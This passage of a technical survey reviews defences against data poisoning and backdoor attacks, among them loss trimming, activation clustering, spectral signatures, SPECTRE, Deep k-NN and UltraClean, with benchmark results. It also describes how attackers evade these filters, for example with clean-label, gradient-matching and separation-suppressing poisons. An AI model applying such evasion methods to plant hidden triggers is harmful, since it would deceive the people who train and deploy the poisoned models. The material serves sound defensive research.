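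The backdoor test used 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of one class and 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each was an image from another class with a small watermark and the target class's label. In one setting, ITLM lowered attack success from 97.5% to 0.1% and left clean accuracy at 90.3%. In the other three, attack success fell from 96–98% to at most 1.3%. ITLM kept 98% of the data, so it removed about 1,000 images when 250 were poisoned.

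These results depended on early stopping. Shen and Sanghavi report poor performance without it, probably because a network that trains for long enough fits the watermarked images as well as the clean ones. The attack was also a standard one that was not designed to evade the filter. Later studies found that networks learn many backdoors faster than clean images. For those backdoors, removing the points with high loss leaves the poison in the training set.

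### Small losses and mislabelled data

Researchers who work on mislabelled data use the same idea, called small-loss selection, to train on large datasets with many non-malicious labelling errors, for example from crowdsourcing. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) explain in *Co-teaching* why low loss is a useful sign of a correct label in this setting. A deep network first learns the simple patterns that many examples share and only later memorizes the exceptions. A cat photograph labelled "truck" contradicts the other cat photographs, so its loss is still high after the first few epochs.

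Selection takes place during training, within each small batch of examples. In epoch $T$, the network trains only on the share

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min(T/10,\; 1)$$

with the lowest loss, where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the share falls to 77.5% in epoch 5 and stays at 55% from epoch 10. Early on, the network's losses don't yet tell much about the labels, so it trains on nearly everything. Later it has to drop the wrong labels before it memorizes them.

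A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label that it accepts once becomes easier to accept again. *MentorNet* (2017) uses a second network that learns which examples the main one should train on. MentorNet can also run with a fixed small-loss rule, and Han and colleagues argue that its errors then accumulate. In their own method, two networks with different initial weights train side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples for the other. They compared the methods on MNIST, with test accuracy in percent:

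| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet, fixed rule | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.05 | 96.70 | 97.25 |
| 50%, random | 66.05 | 90.05 | 91.32 |
| 45%, always the same wrong class | 56.52 | 80.88 | 87.63 |

All three methods did worst when the wrong labels agreed with one another, even though fewer labels were wrong than in the 50% case. When half the labels are wrong at random across ten classes, the correct label is still nine times as common as any particular wrong one. When 45% of the sevens are labeled "eight", correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 55 to 45.

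Poisons can be far more consistent with one another than accidental errors are. Fitting one randomly mislabelled photograph does not help a network fit the next, so the losses stay high. When poisons share a trigger, fitting some of them lowers the loss on the others, and a trigger that appears in no clean image does not conflict with anything the network has learned from clean data. Such poisons may have high loss for only a few epochs, as in the ITLM test, or for hardly any time.

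*Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022) describes a stronger attacker, who controls half of the training points and can read the network's predictions after each epoch. During training, the attacker sets every controlled target value slightly above the current prediction, so these points always have the lowest losses. A defender who removes the half with the highest losses therefore removes all the clean data, and the network fits the attacker's targets. Few real attackers have this kind of access.

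### Guessing the poison rate

All the methods so far need to know how much of the data is bad. TRIM received the true number of poisoned points, Han and colleagues assumed a known error rate, and Shen and Sanghavi set the share of data to keep relative to the true clean share. On their MNIST sample with 10% random label errors, keeping 5 percentage points less than the clean share gave 92.4% accuracy, about the same as no filter, and keeping 15 percentage points less gave 90.3%. The extra examples that a loss filter deletes are the clean ones the model fits worst.

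In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) studied this problem for TRIM. They put 4% poison into the three datasets of the 2018 study and ran TRIM with guesses of the poison fraction from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest at 4%. Lower guesses left poison in the data, and higher ones removed useful points. A defender can't find the right guess by testing on held-out data, because that data comes from the same source and probably contains poison too.

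Their solution, iTrim, uses the training loss. It runs TRIM with several evenly spaced guesses and records the loss $L^{(i)}$ on the kept points each time. While some poison remains, the loss drops steeply from one guess to the next. Once all the poison has gone, the curve becomes nearly flat. iTrim picks the first guess for which

$$|L^{(i)} - L^{(i-1)}| < t$$

with $t = 0.001$. Because it compares neighbouring guesses, the rule stops one step after the curve has flattened and removes slightly more than necessary.

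The tests used 26 datasets, seven regression models including neural networks, and a new attack called Flip. Flip takes real points whose target value is near one end of the allowed range and moves the value to the other end, so the attacker needs only a sample of similar data, not knowledge of the model. Müller and colleagues set TRIM's assumed poison rate to 14%, since a cautious defender would rather overestimate it, and used the same figure as iTrim's upper limit. iTrim did better throughout, especially when the true poison rate was far below 14%. One run took 1.6 minutes on average.

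They also used the warfarin dataset again. Its 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7% of the data each, so one dishonest contributor could plausibly insert 2% poison. The table gives the average error in the predicted weekly dose.

| | Median of seven models | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.49 | 8.40 |
| 2% poison | 11.07 | 8.46 |
| 2% poison, iTrim | 8.51 | 8.41 |

In the typical model, the poison cut the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one by 21%. iTrim reversed nearly all of that drop. Huber regression withstood the Flip attack without a filter, although it had failed against the 2018 attack.

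iTrim relies on the loss curve flattening suddenly. Flip produces this pattern because its target values are as wrong as the range allows. If the poisons had only moderate errors, the loss might fall gradually, and the curve would not show where the poison ends. Müller and colleagues also chose $t$ from the results on the same 26 datasets, although they found that any value between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well.

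### Regression results from 2025 and 2026

Defenders have since tried high-loss removal on fine-tuning data for language models. For regression, newer theory deals with remote inputs like the one at $x = 10$. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) describes a 2025 proof for a procedure that filters the inputs and then minimizes the trimmed squared error. With one more correction step, the procedure's error bound is close to the best possible. In the worked example, an input filter could remove the point at $x = 10$ before any fitting and leave $w = 1$. However, the 2025 proof depends on the model being linear. The 2026 paper proves a bound for nonlinear regression without an input filter, using an estimator that ignores the losses in the tails.

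Filtering the inputs doesn't help when only the labels are wrong. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) tested trimming on models whose predictions feed into a later optimization problem, such as choosing a route from predicted travel times. The trimmed model was trained for three rounds using the true corruption rate. Trimming beat every other method when the label errors were random. When all the errors were in a harmful direction, it did worse than the paper's own method, which gives suspicious points less weight. The paper concludes that methods of this kind need the corrupted labels to be outliers, and that trimming also depends on knowing the corruption rate and the type of noise.

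Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same weakness with deliberate poison. TRIM and Proda are among the defenses that failed against their stealthy attack. They also warn that guessing the poison rate wrong can make a model worse even when its training data contains no poison.

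## Filters on a network's internal features, 2018–2021

In 2018, researchers began training a network on the suspect data and searching its internal feature vectors for poisoned points. They did this because a small trigger can be hard to detect in raw pixels and the points containing it can have low loss.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sorted each class of a poisoned MNIST set into two groups, once using the pixels and once using the network's last hidden layer. With 10% poison, sorting by pixels put only 58.6% of the images in the right group, little better than chance, while sorting by the hidden layer did so for 99.97%.

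The proposed explanation is that the network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a photograph of a deer "deer" because it has learned what deer look like. If an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a truck and labels it "deer", the network has to rely on the trigger, but it still detects the features of a truck. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* argues that training should also amplify the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone is such a strong clue to the label.

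### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues called their filter activation clustering. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's output for every training example, and group the outputs by label.
3. Compress each output to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
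4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three tests on ten classes, each with and without poison.

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspicious cluster and let it classify that cluster. Divide the number of examples that get their own label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for clean ones.
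- **Size.** Clean classes split into two clusters of similar size, or 70/30 at worst, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the ranges overlap.

The size test can also fail, because the clean fours in MNIST split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split in a class of traffic signs with 30% poison. Chen and colleagues recommended reclassification, although it requires another training run.

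The filter also separated poison perfectly in two other tests. In one, the attacker put a picture of a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. In the other, the attacker added a signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. When sevens, eights and nines shared one label and the poisoned images came from fours, fives and sixes, the filter still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because training required the network to distinguish sevens and eights from fours, but not from each other.

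These tests used poison rates of 10% to 33% within the target class. At lower rates, k-means may produce a different split, because it minimizes the variance within its two clusters. Suppose the clean points are normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ along their widest direction. Cutting them in half along that direction removes about $0.64\sigma^2$ of the variance. Separating a share $\varepsilon$ of poisons at distance $L$ removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)L^2$. The poisons get their own cluster only if $L$ is above about $2.7\sigma$ at 10% poison, or $8\sigma$ at 1%.

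### One direction that the poisons share

Spectral signatures, also from 2018, gives each point a score instead of forcing a split. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of every example in a class from one of the later layers. The score is the same as SEVER's, with features in place of gradients:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

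Here $\hat R$ is the class average and $v$ is the top singular vector of the centred features. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, the defender removes the fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of its examples with the highest scores. The target class is unknown, so the defender filters every class this way before training a new network from scratch.

The 2018 tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In a class of birds, the largest singular value was 1,194. Adding planes with a trigger and the label "bird" created a new main direction, which raised the largest singular value to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The poisoned images' vectors were also somewhat longer than those of clean images, but the two ranges overlapped too much for length to serve as a score.

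With 250 poisons, the filter usually left fewer than 25 of them. In the worst case it left 57, so it caught only 77%. That is below the 80% standard for a detector mentioned earlier, but the filter still worked as a defense because the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With a limit of 250 poisons per class, it deleted 375 images from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of them were clean, but clean accuracy hardly changed.

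*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* also proves when the score is enough. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the averages of the clean and poisoned vectors, and let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold on the score catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisons and flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean points. At 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24. The constant 6 is not the best possible, but the pattern matches the calculation for k-means, where rarer poisons also have to lie farther away.

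A class with a lot of natural variation has a larger $\sigma$, which should make detection harder. The researchers tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding cars with a trigger, and the filter still removed every poison. They also found that robust training methods from the same family as SEVER could not reliably detect the same poisons.

### SPECTRE: rescale before looking for a direction

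As with SEVER's gradients, poison does not always cause the largest variance in a class. For example, the feature vectors of one class could be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper. The 950 clean dots form a long flat band, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The 50 poisoned dots have the same horizontal spread, but all lie 6 units above the middle of the band. A person would immediately notice the row of dots above the band.

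The variance of all 1,000 dots is about 100 from left to right and only 2.7 from bottom to top, so the top singular vector points along the band and doesn't separate the poisons from the clean dots. Spectral signatures would then remove the dots at the two ends of the band. If the method removed 75 dots, only about four would be poisons.

SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean dots alone, using the same kind of robust estimator that SEVER builds on. It then divides out that covariance, a step called whitening. In the drawing, this shrinks every horizontal position to a tenth and leaves the vertical positions unchanged. The band becomes a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the poisons are still 6 units above its centre. With the poisons included, the variance is now 1 from left to right and 2.7 from bottom to top, so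 the direction of greatest variance points at the poisons.

The covariance estimate has to be robust, because whitening with the ordinary covariance of all 1,000 dots would make the variance exactly 1 in both directions, and neither would stand out.

On real features, SPECTRE works like this:

1. Project the feature vectors of a class onto their top $k$ directions. This matters because the vectors in the tests had 4,096 entries, and 5,000 images are too few to estimate so large a covariance robustly.
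2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly, and whiten all the vectors.
3. Compute the covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of the whitened vectors $\tilde h$ and give each a quantum entropy score,

$$s(\tilde h) = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\, \tilde h}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

4. Remove the highest-scoring points, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons, and retrain.

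With $\alpha = 0$, the score weights every direction equally, and with a very large $\alpha$ it counts only the top one. SPECTRE uses $\alpha = 4$, which gives the vertical direction in the drawing 98% of the weight. A poisoned dot scores about 35, compared with about 1 for a typical clean dot. The filter tries several values of $k$ for every class and keeps the combination of class and $k$ with the highest average score, which also identifies the class under attack.

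Its original tests used CIFAR-10 with pictures of trucks that had one altered pixel and the label "deer". They also included a version of the attack with three different pixels. Each poison contains only one of them, which spreads the poisons over several directions, and the attacker uses all three at test time. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Poisons | Trigger pixels | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
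|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 1 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 3 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 3 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 one-pixel poisons, the two older filters made the attack stronger because they deleted clean deer images and left most of the poison. Much of SPECTRE's advantage came from robust estimation. When it whitened the features with the ordinary covariance, it found 51 of the 125 poisons instead of 124.

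With 250 poisons, spectral signatures performed much worse than in the 2018 tests, which used different class pairs and triggers. The activation clustering figures come from a modified version that removed a fixed number of points at random from the poisoned cluster. All the filters received the true number of poisons.

SPECTRE has been less dependable in other researchers' tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisons from the clean data on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers supplied the class under attack.

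### Comparing a point's label with its neighbours'

Deep k-NN defends against targeted clean-label poisoning attacks. The attacker picks one photograph, such as one of an airplane, that they want the model to classify as a frog. They then slightly alter some frog photographs so that a person still sees frogs, but the network's features for them are close to the airplane's. A model trained to classify the altered images as frogs will then classify the airplane as a frog too.

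The altered frogs have the label "frog" but lie among airplanes in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to filter the training set. It removes a training point if the point's label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. For example, with two poisons and $k = 3$, the neighbours of one poisoned frog are the other poison and two airplanes. The most common label is "airplane", so the filter removes the poisoned frog.

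In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons so that poisons cannot make up a majority of the neighbours. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score used on raw data, this rule can catch a tight cluster of poisons if $k$ is large enough to include the clean points around it.

Peri and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10. Feature collision moves 50 poisons as close as possible to the target, and convex polytope surrounds the target with 5 poisons. They compared the filter with two others, one based on distance from the class centroid in feature space and one that uses a one-class support vector machine.

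| | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

No attack succeeded after Deep k-NN filtered the data. However, the network that computed the features had trained only on clean images, and the poison appeared only in the fine-tuning data. The defender therefore had a large trusted dataset, which activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE do not need.

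Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. If $k$ is too small, the filter can miss a tight cluster of poisons, and if it is more than about four times the class size, the filter removes so many clean images that accuracy drops sharply. The filter also became less reliable when the target's class had under 70% as many images as the others. Copying the smaller class's images until the sizes matched fixed this.

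*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tested the filter against a newer attack of the same kind and also found that the filter caught every poison once $k$ was about twice the number of poisons. But most poisons got past it when they outnumbered the images in the target's true class, because their neighbours were then mostly other poisons. The filter was also less effective when the target didn't belong to any class in the training set.

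### When poisons do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisons lie apart in feature space from clean examples with the same label. Deep k-NN similarly assumes that poisons lie among examples of another class. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only some of the training data to avoid this separation, but called for more work on the question.

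Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean images formed separate clusters in a network's internal features under a diverse set of existing backdoor attacks. They then designed attacks that largely suppressed this separation, and the filters that depend on it performed poorly. Attack success remained high and clean accuracy hardly changed. Earlier attacks with this aim had required control over the training process, but these only required altering a small part of the data.

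The separation arises because the trigger alone is enough to predict the target label. In the attacks by Qi and colleagues, some images with a trigger kept their correct labels, so the network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. As a result, no single signal dominated the features of the poisoned images. This shows that an attacker who knows about these filters can evade them, not that most attacks do.

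A subtle trigger can evade these filters even when the attack is not designed to do so. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned images do not separate well, which fits the older filters' poor results in the SPECTRE tests. Clean-label backdoors can be even harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

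A better measure of separation cannot fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoor examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, because a training algorithm treats a trigger like any other feature that predicts a label.

In 2025, researchers were still adapting these methods while criticizing their assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examined spectral signatures for models that process program code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used separation to detect backdoored models rather than individual poisoned examples, but criticized measuring it by clustering or distance, as is usual.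 *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) reports that recent strong attacks easily break the separation in feature space, and proposes a detector based on the influence of training examples instead.

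## Why clean-label poisons look normal to these filters, 2018–2026

Filters on internal features work best when the attacker has changed an example's label. The explanation in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* depends on the changed label, which forces the trigger to override what the image shows and so leave a strong signal in the features. A clean-label poison doesn't need to override anything. For example, an attacker can slightly alter the pixels of a frog photograph and keep the label "frog", which gives a filter much less evidence of poisoning.

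### Images that imitate another image

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature collision, one of the two attacks that Deep k-NN caught almost completely. The attacker makes a frog photograph resemble a chosen airplane in feature space. They don't need access to the labels or the training set, because putting the image online and waiting for someone to collect it can be enough.

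Shafahi and colleagues first tested a defender who retrained only the last layer of an existing network, using 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They tried each of 1,099 test photographs as the target, adding one poison each time, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on the other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They warn that such complete success is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to learn from, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison.

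When the defender retrained all the layers on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. The network's early layers changed until it grouped the altered frog with other frogs again and kept the target airplane with other airplanes. The attack worked again with 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. When the goal was to have a bird classified as a dog, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

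A poison's position in feature space depends on which network computes the features. In a network that has never trained on the poison, an altered frog image lies among airplanes, so its label differs from its neighbours'. Peri and colleagues used such a network, which probably explains much of Deep k-NN's success. Spectral signatures and activation clustering use a network trained on the suspect data, where the same image may lie among other frogs.

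### Images that imitate the effect of a wrong label

Feature collision works poorly when the defender trains a network from scratch, because the features the attacker targeted no longer exist. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed in that setting, but it needed a lot of compute. Later that year, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues) succeeded with much less.

If an attacker inserted the airplane with the label "frog", the network would learn that label, but a reviewer would notice it. The attacker can instead alter a number of real frog photographs so that the sum of their gradients points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled airplane. Each training step that fits these frogs then also moves the network a little towards classifying the airplane as a frog. The altered frogs don't have to resemble the airplane, even in feature space.

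The attack succeeded 80% of the time on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, while altering only 0.05% of the images and changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 16 steps, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for feature collision in the same test. Clean accuracy fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

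The attack succeeded less often when the defender used a different kind of network from the one the attacker prepared for. In a benchmark with a limit of 8 steps, it succeeded in 45% of trials on the same kind of network, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third. Preparing the poisons against all three kinds at once raised the success rate on the third to 35%.

### Clean-label backdoors

A network may learn very little from a trigger added to an ordinary frog photograph, since it can recognise the frog without the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) therefore used images that still look like their label but are hard for a network to classify, so that the trigger is easier to learn than the image's own features.

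*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes another kind of clean-label poisoning, in which the training images don't contain the trigger. The attacker alters images of the target class so that their features are close to those of images with the trigger, and shows the model the trigger only after training. Searching the training images for a repeated patch would find nothing.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label backdoors need more poison than dirty-label ones and generally succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an exception, an attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images out of 50,000. With so few poisons, nearly everything a filter removed would probably be clean.

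### Four signals and what happens to them

Small pixel changes barely affect an image's distance from its class centroid. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image typically differs from the class average by a quarter of the possible range, the image lies about 13.9 from the centroid. Changing every number by the full 16 steps out of 255, in ways unrelated to the image, would increase that distance to about 14.3. This 3% increase is far smaller than the ordinary differences between photographs. A small pixel change can have a large effect in feature space, but the attack in *Witches' Brew* doesn't need to move the features far.

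Human reviewers find nothing wrong with clean-label poisons because the labels are correct. Deep k-NN compares each point's label with those of its nearest neighbours, which helps against feature collision if the defender has a clean network. It finds little disagreement when altered frog images lie among other frogs in feature space.

**Final loss.** A network that has learned what frogs look like can easily fit an altered frog, so the loss on that image should be low at the end of training. Removing the points with the highest loss would then mostly delete unusual clean images. Turner's deliberately difficult images are a partial exception, because their loss might stay high until the network learns the trigger.

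The gradient attack is especially hard to catch with filters that score one point at a time. In an invented example, a class has 4,500 clean images and 500 poisons. Let $u$ be the direction in which the mislabelled airplane would push the model. Along $u$, the clean gradients have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the poisoned ones have mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation. About 31% of the clean images score above 0.5, so a typical poison does not stand out. But together the poisons push the model by a total of 250 along $u$, compared with a typical random total of 67 from all the clean images.

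Suppose the defender somehow knew $u$ and deleted the 500 images with the highest scores along it. That would catch only about 100 of the 500 poisons, twice as many as deleting images at random. SEVER has to find $u$ first, by looking for the direction with the largest variance. The poisons raise the variance along $u$ by

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.02$$

which is too little to stand out. Real gradients change during training, and a filter could follow them over many epochs. EPIC does something like this by looking for isolated gradients while the network trains, and *Have You Poisoned My Data* (2024) calls it the state of the art in detecting clean-label poisons.

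### What the filters caught in tests

Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against their own CIFAR-10 poisons. They had altered 2,000 images, 4% of the training set, all from one class of 5,000. The table shows how many of the removed images were poisons, averaged over six attacks.

| Images removed from the class | Outlier filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

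The larger cut left 1,533 poisons in the data, about three times the 500 that gave the attack a success rate of about 90% in Geiping and colleagues' other experiments. They conclude that filtering works about as well as guessing against this attack. In feature space, the poisons' distances from the class centroid were similar to those of clean images, and the poisons did not cluster around the target.

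This test was hard for the filter in one respect: 40% of the class was poisoned, so the poisons helped define what a normal member looked like. The result is weaker evidence about an attack with 0.1% poison, where a filter would have cleaner data to compare against but fewer poisons to find.

A filter that caught half of the poisons might not have stopped the attack. In five runs on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of the training data, poisoned and clean alike, and the attack still succeeded every time. With 70% deleted, it succeeded in 60% of runs.

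They also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each example's influence on the model. It reduced attack success to below 15% only when accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 20 points. They recommend securing the whole data pipeline instead of relying on detection.

Spectral signatures also did badly against clean-label backdoors in *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023). Against Turner's attack on CIFAR-10, the filter caught 52% to 81% of the poisons. After retraining, the backdoor still worked about 98% of the time or more, and two of the three versions of the attack worked better than before filtering. Zhao and Lao suggest that the filter deleted so many clean images that the poisoned share of the training set rose.

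### A different score can find them

These results show that some clean-label poisons are normal on particular scores. They could still be unusual on another. UltraClean, Zhao and Lao's own filter, doesn't ask whether an image is far from its class. It measures how much the network's answer depends on fine detail in the image:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Make two smoothed copies of every training image, each with a different standard method for removing noise.
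3. Run the image and both copies through the network, which gives three lists of class probabilities, $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$.
4. Compute the score $s = \|v - v_1\|_1 + \|v - v_2\|_1$, the total difference in probabilities.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain.

For example, a network might give a clean frog a 98% probability of being a frog, and 95% after smoothing. With two classes, the smoothed copy adds 0.06 to the score. If smoothing disturbs the trigger on a poisoned frog and its probability drops from 98% to 50%, the smoothed copy adds 0.96. Zhao and Lao found that comparing pixels alone could not separate clean images from poisoned ones, because smoothing changes both only a little. The difference grows as the images pass through the network's layers.

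The table compares the two filters on three versions of Turner's attack. In these tests the defender knew which class the attacker was targeting.

| How the attacker made the images hard to classify | Success, no filter | Caught by spectral signatures | Success afterwards | Caught by UltraClean | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 83.0% | 52.1% | 98.0% | 79.8% | 26.9% |
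| Small pixel changes, limited in total size | 100.0% | 81.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 1.1% |
| Small pixel changes, limited per pixel | 97.2% | 69.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 1.1% |

Against the hidden-trigger attack, spectral signatures caught none of the poisons in eight of ten ImageNet classes, while UltraClean caught between 72% and 100% in each of the ten. In one class, the attack still worked 27.5% of the time after UltraClean removed 86% of the poisons.

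A defender usually doesn't know the target class, so Zhao and Lao also filtered whole datasets. With 400 hidden-trigger poisons in ImageNet, removing the top 4% caught 334 of them (83.5%) and reduced attack success from 48% to zero. This meant deleting at least 40,000 images, but accuracy hardly changed.

UltraClean was much weaker against a backdoor that adds a faint wave pattern to traffic signs. Removing 30% of the whole dataset caught 39.9% of the poisons, not much better than the 30% expected from chance, and removing 10% caught 9.5%. Removing 30% still reduced attack success from 51.5% to 1.9%, but accuracy also fell from 95.5% to 88.5%. Discussing a similar result, Zhao and Lao suggest that the filter may remove the poisons that matter most. If so, the share caught understates the benefit, but their tests don't settle this.

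When Turner's attack was weakened to make the poisons less noisy, UltraClean still caught 71% to 89% of them, but the backdoor worked 22% to 48% of the time after retraining. This test only reduced the strength of the attack's changes. Poisons designed to keep the network's prediction stable under smoothing could be harder to catch.

### Scoring groups of network traffic and malware

Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity that they lack with photographs. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign network traffic and software. The attacker plants a trigger in benign training examples, which keep their correct label, and later adds the trigger to malware so that the classifier classifies it as benign.

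Effective triggers tend to use the features that matter most to the classifier, so the defender can ignore nearly all the others, which makes clustering much easier. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for software. They then clustered the benign examples by density and assumed the largest cluster was clean.

Next, the defender trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious examples, measures the average loss of every other cluster, and accepts the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss. The defender retrains on the larger set and repeats this until 80% of the clusters have been accepted, then discards the rest as suspect.

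This method uses loss, which fails as a signal when a network has already trained on the poison. Loss is more informative here because it is measured before the model trains on the data, and on whole clusters instead of single points. In one experiment with about 700 clusters, a model trained without the poisoned cluster had a high loss on it, and adding any other cluster to the training data hardly lowered that loss.

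After filtering, attack success on botnet traffic was between 0% and 6.45% at several poison rates up to 5%. The retrained classifiers wrongly flagged on average between 0.02% and 0.21% of benign traffic. The defender can also overwrite the most important features of suspicious examples with values from accepted ones, instead of deleting the examples. For one type of model, that kept more accuracy but left attack success as high as 11%.

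The method assumes that the attacker uses important features, poisons only benign examples and adds few enough poisons that the largest cluster stays clean. It also requires many training runs, which is realistic for the small models common in security. A photograph has no short list of pixels equivalent to those 4 or 16 features.

Severi and colleagues also tested a stealthier trigger, generated to resemble normal traffic. More of those poisons got through the filter, but the attack was weaker.

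### Is a strong attack always visible?

If stronger attacks were always easier to detect, defenders could hope to catch the dangerous ones. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed how an attack's strength relates to its detectability in kernel ridge regression, a model that predicts the value for a new input from the values of similar training points. This model exactly describes certain neural networks in the limit of infinite width.

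Suppose the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisons with label 1, and the triggered input lies at distance $r$ from them. Similarity falls off with distance as $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets how far the influence of a training point reaches. The poisons then change the prediction for the triggered input by

$$\Delta f = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\,\frac{m}{c + m}$$

where $c$ is the number of training points times the strength of the regularization. Granziol measures visibility by the curvature of the loss, roughly how sharply it bends as the input changes. The poisons add a spike to the curvature, with size

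$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

At a fixed distance, doubling the attack's effect makes the spike four times as large. A weak attack can therefore stay below the normal curvature of clean data while a stronger one stands out. But the spike also depends on $r$. With $\ell = 1$ and $m = 9c$, the formulas give:

| Distance $r$ | Effect on the prediction | Curvature spike |
|---|---|---|
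| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
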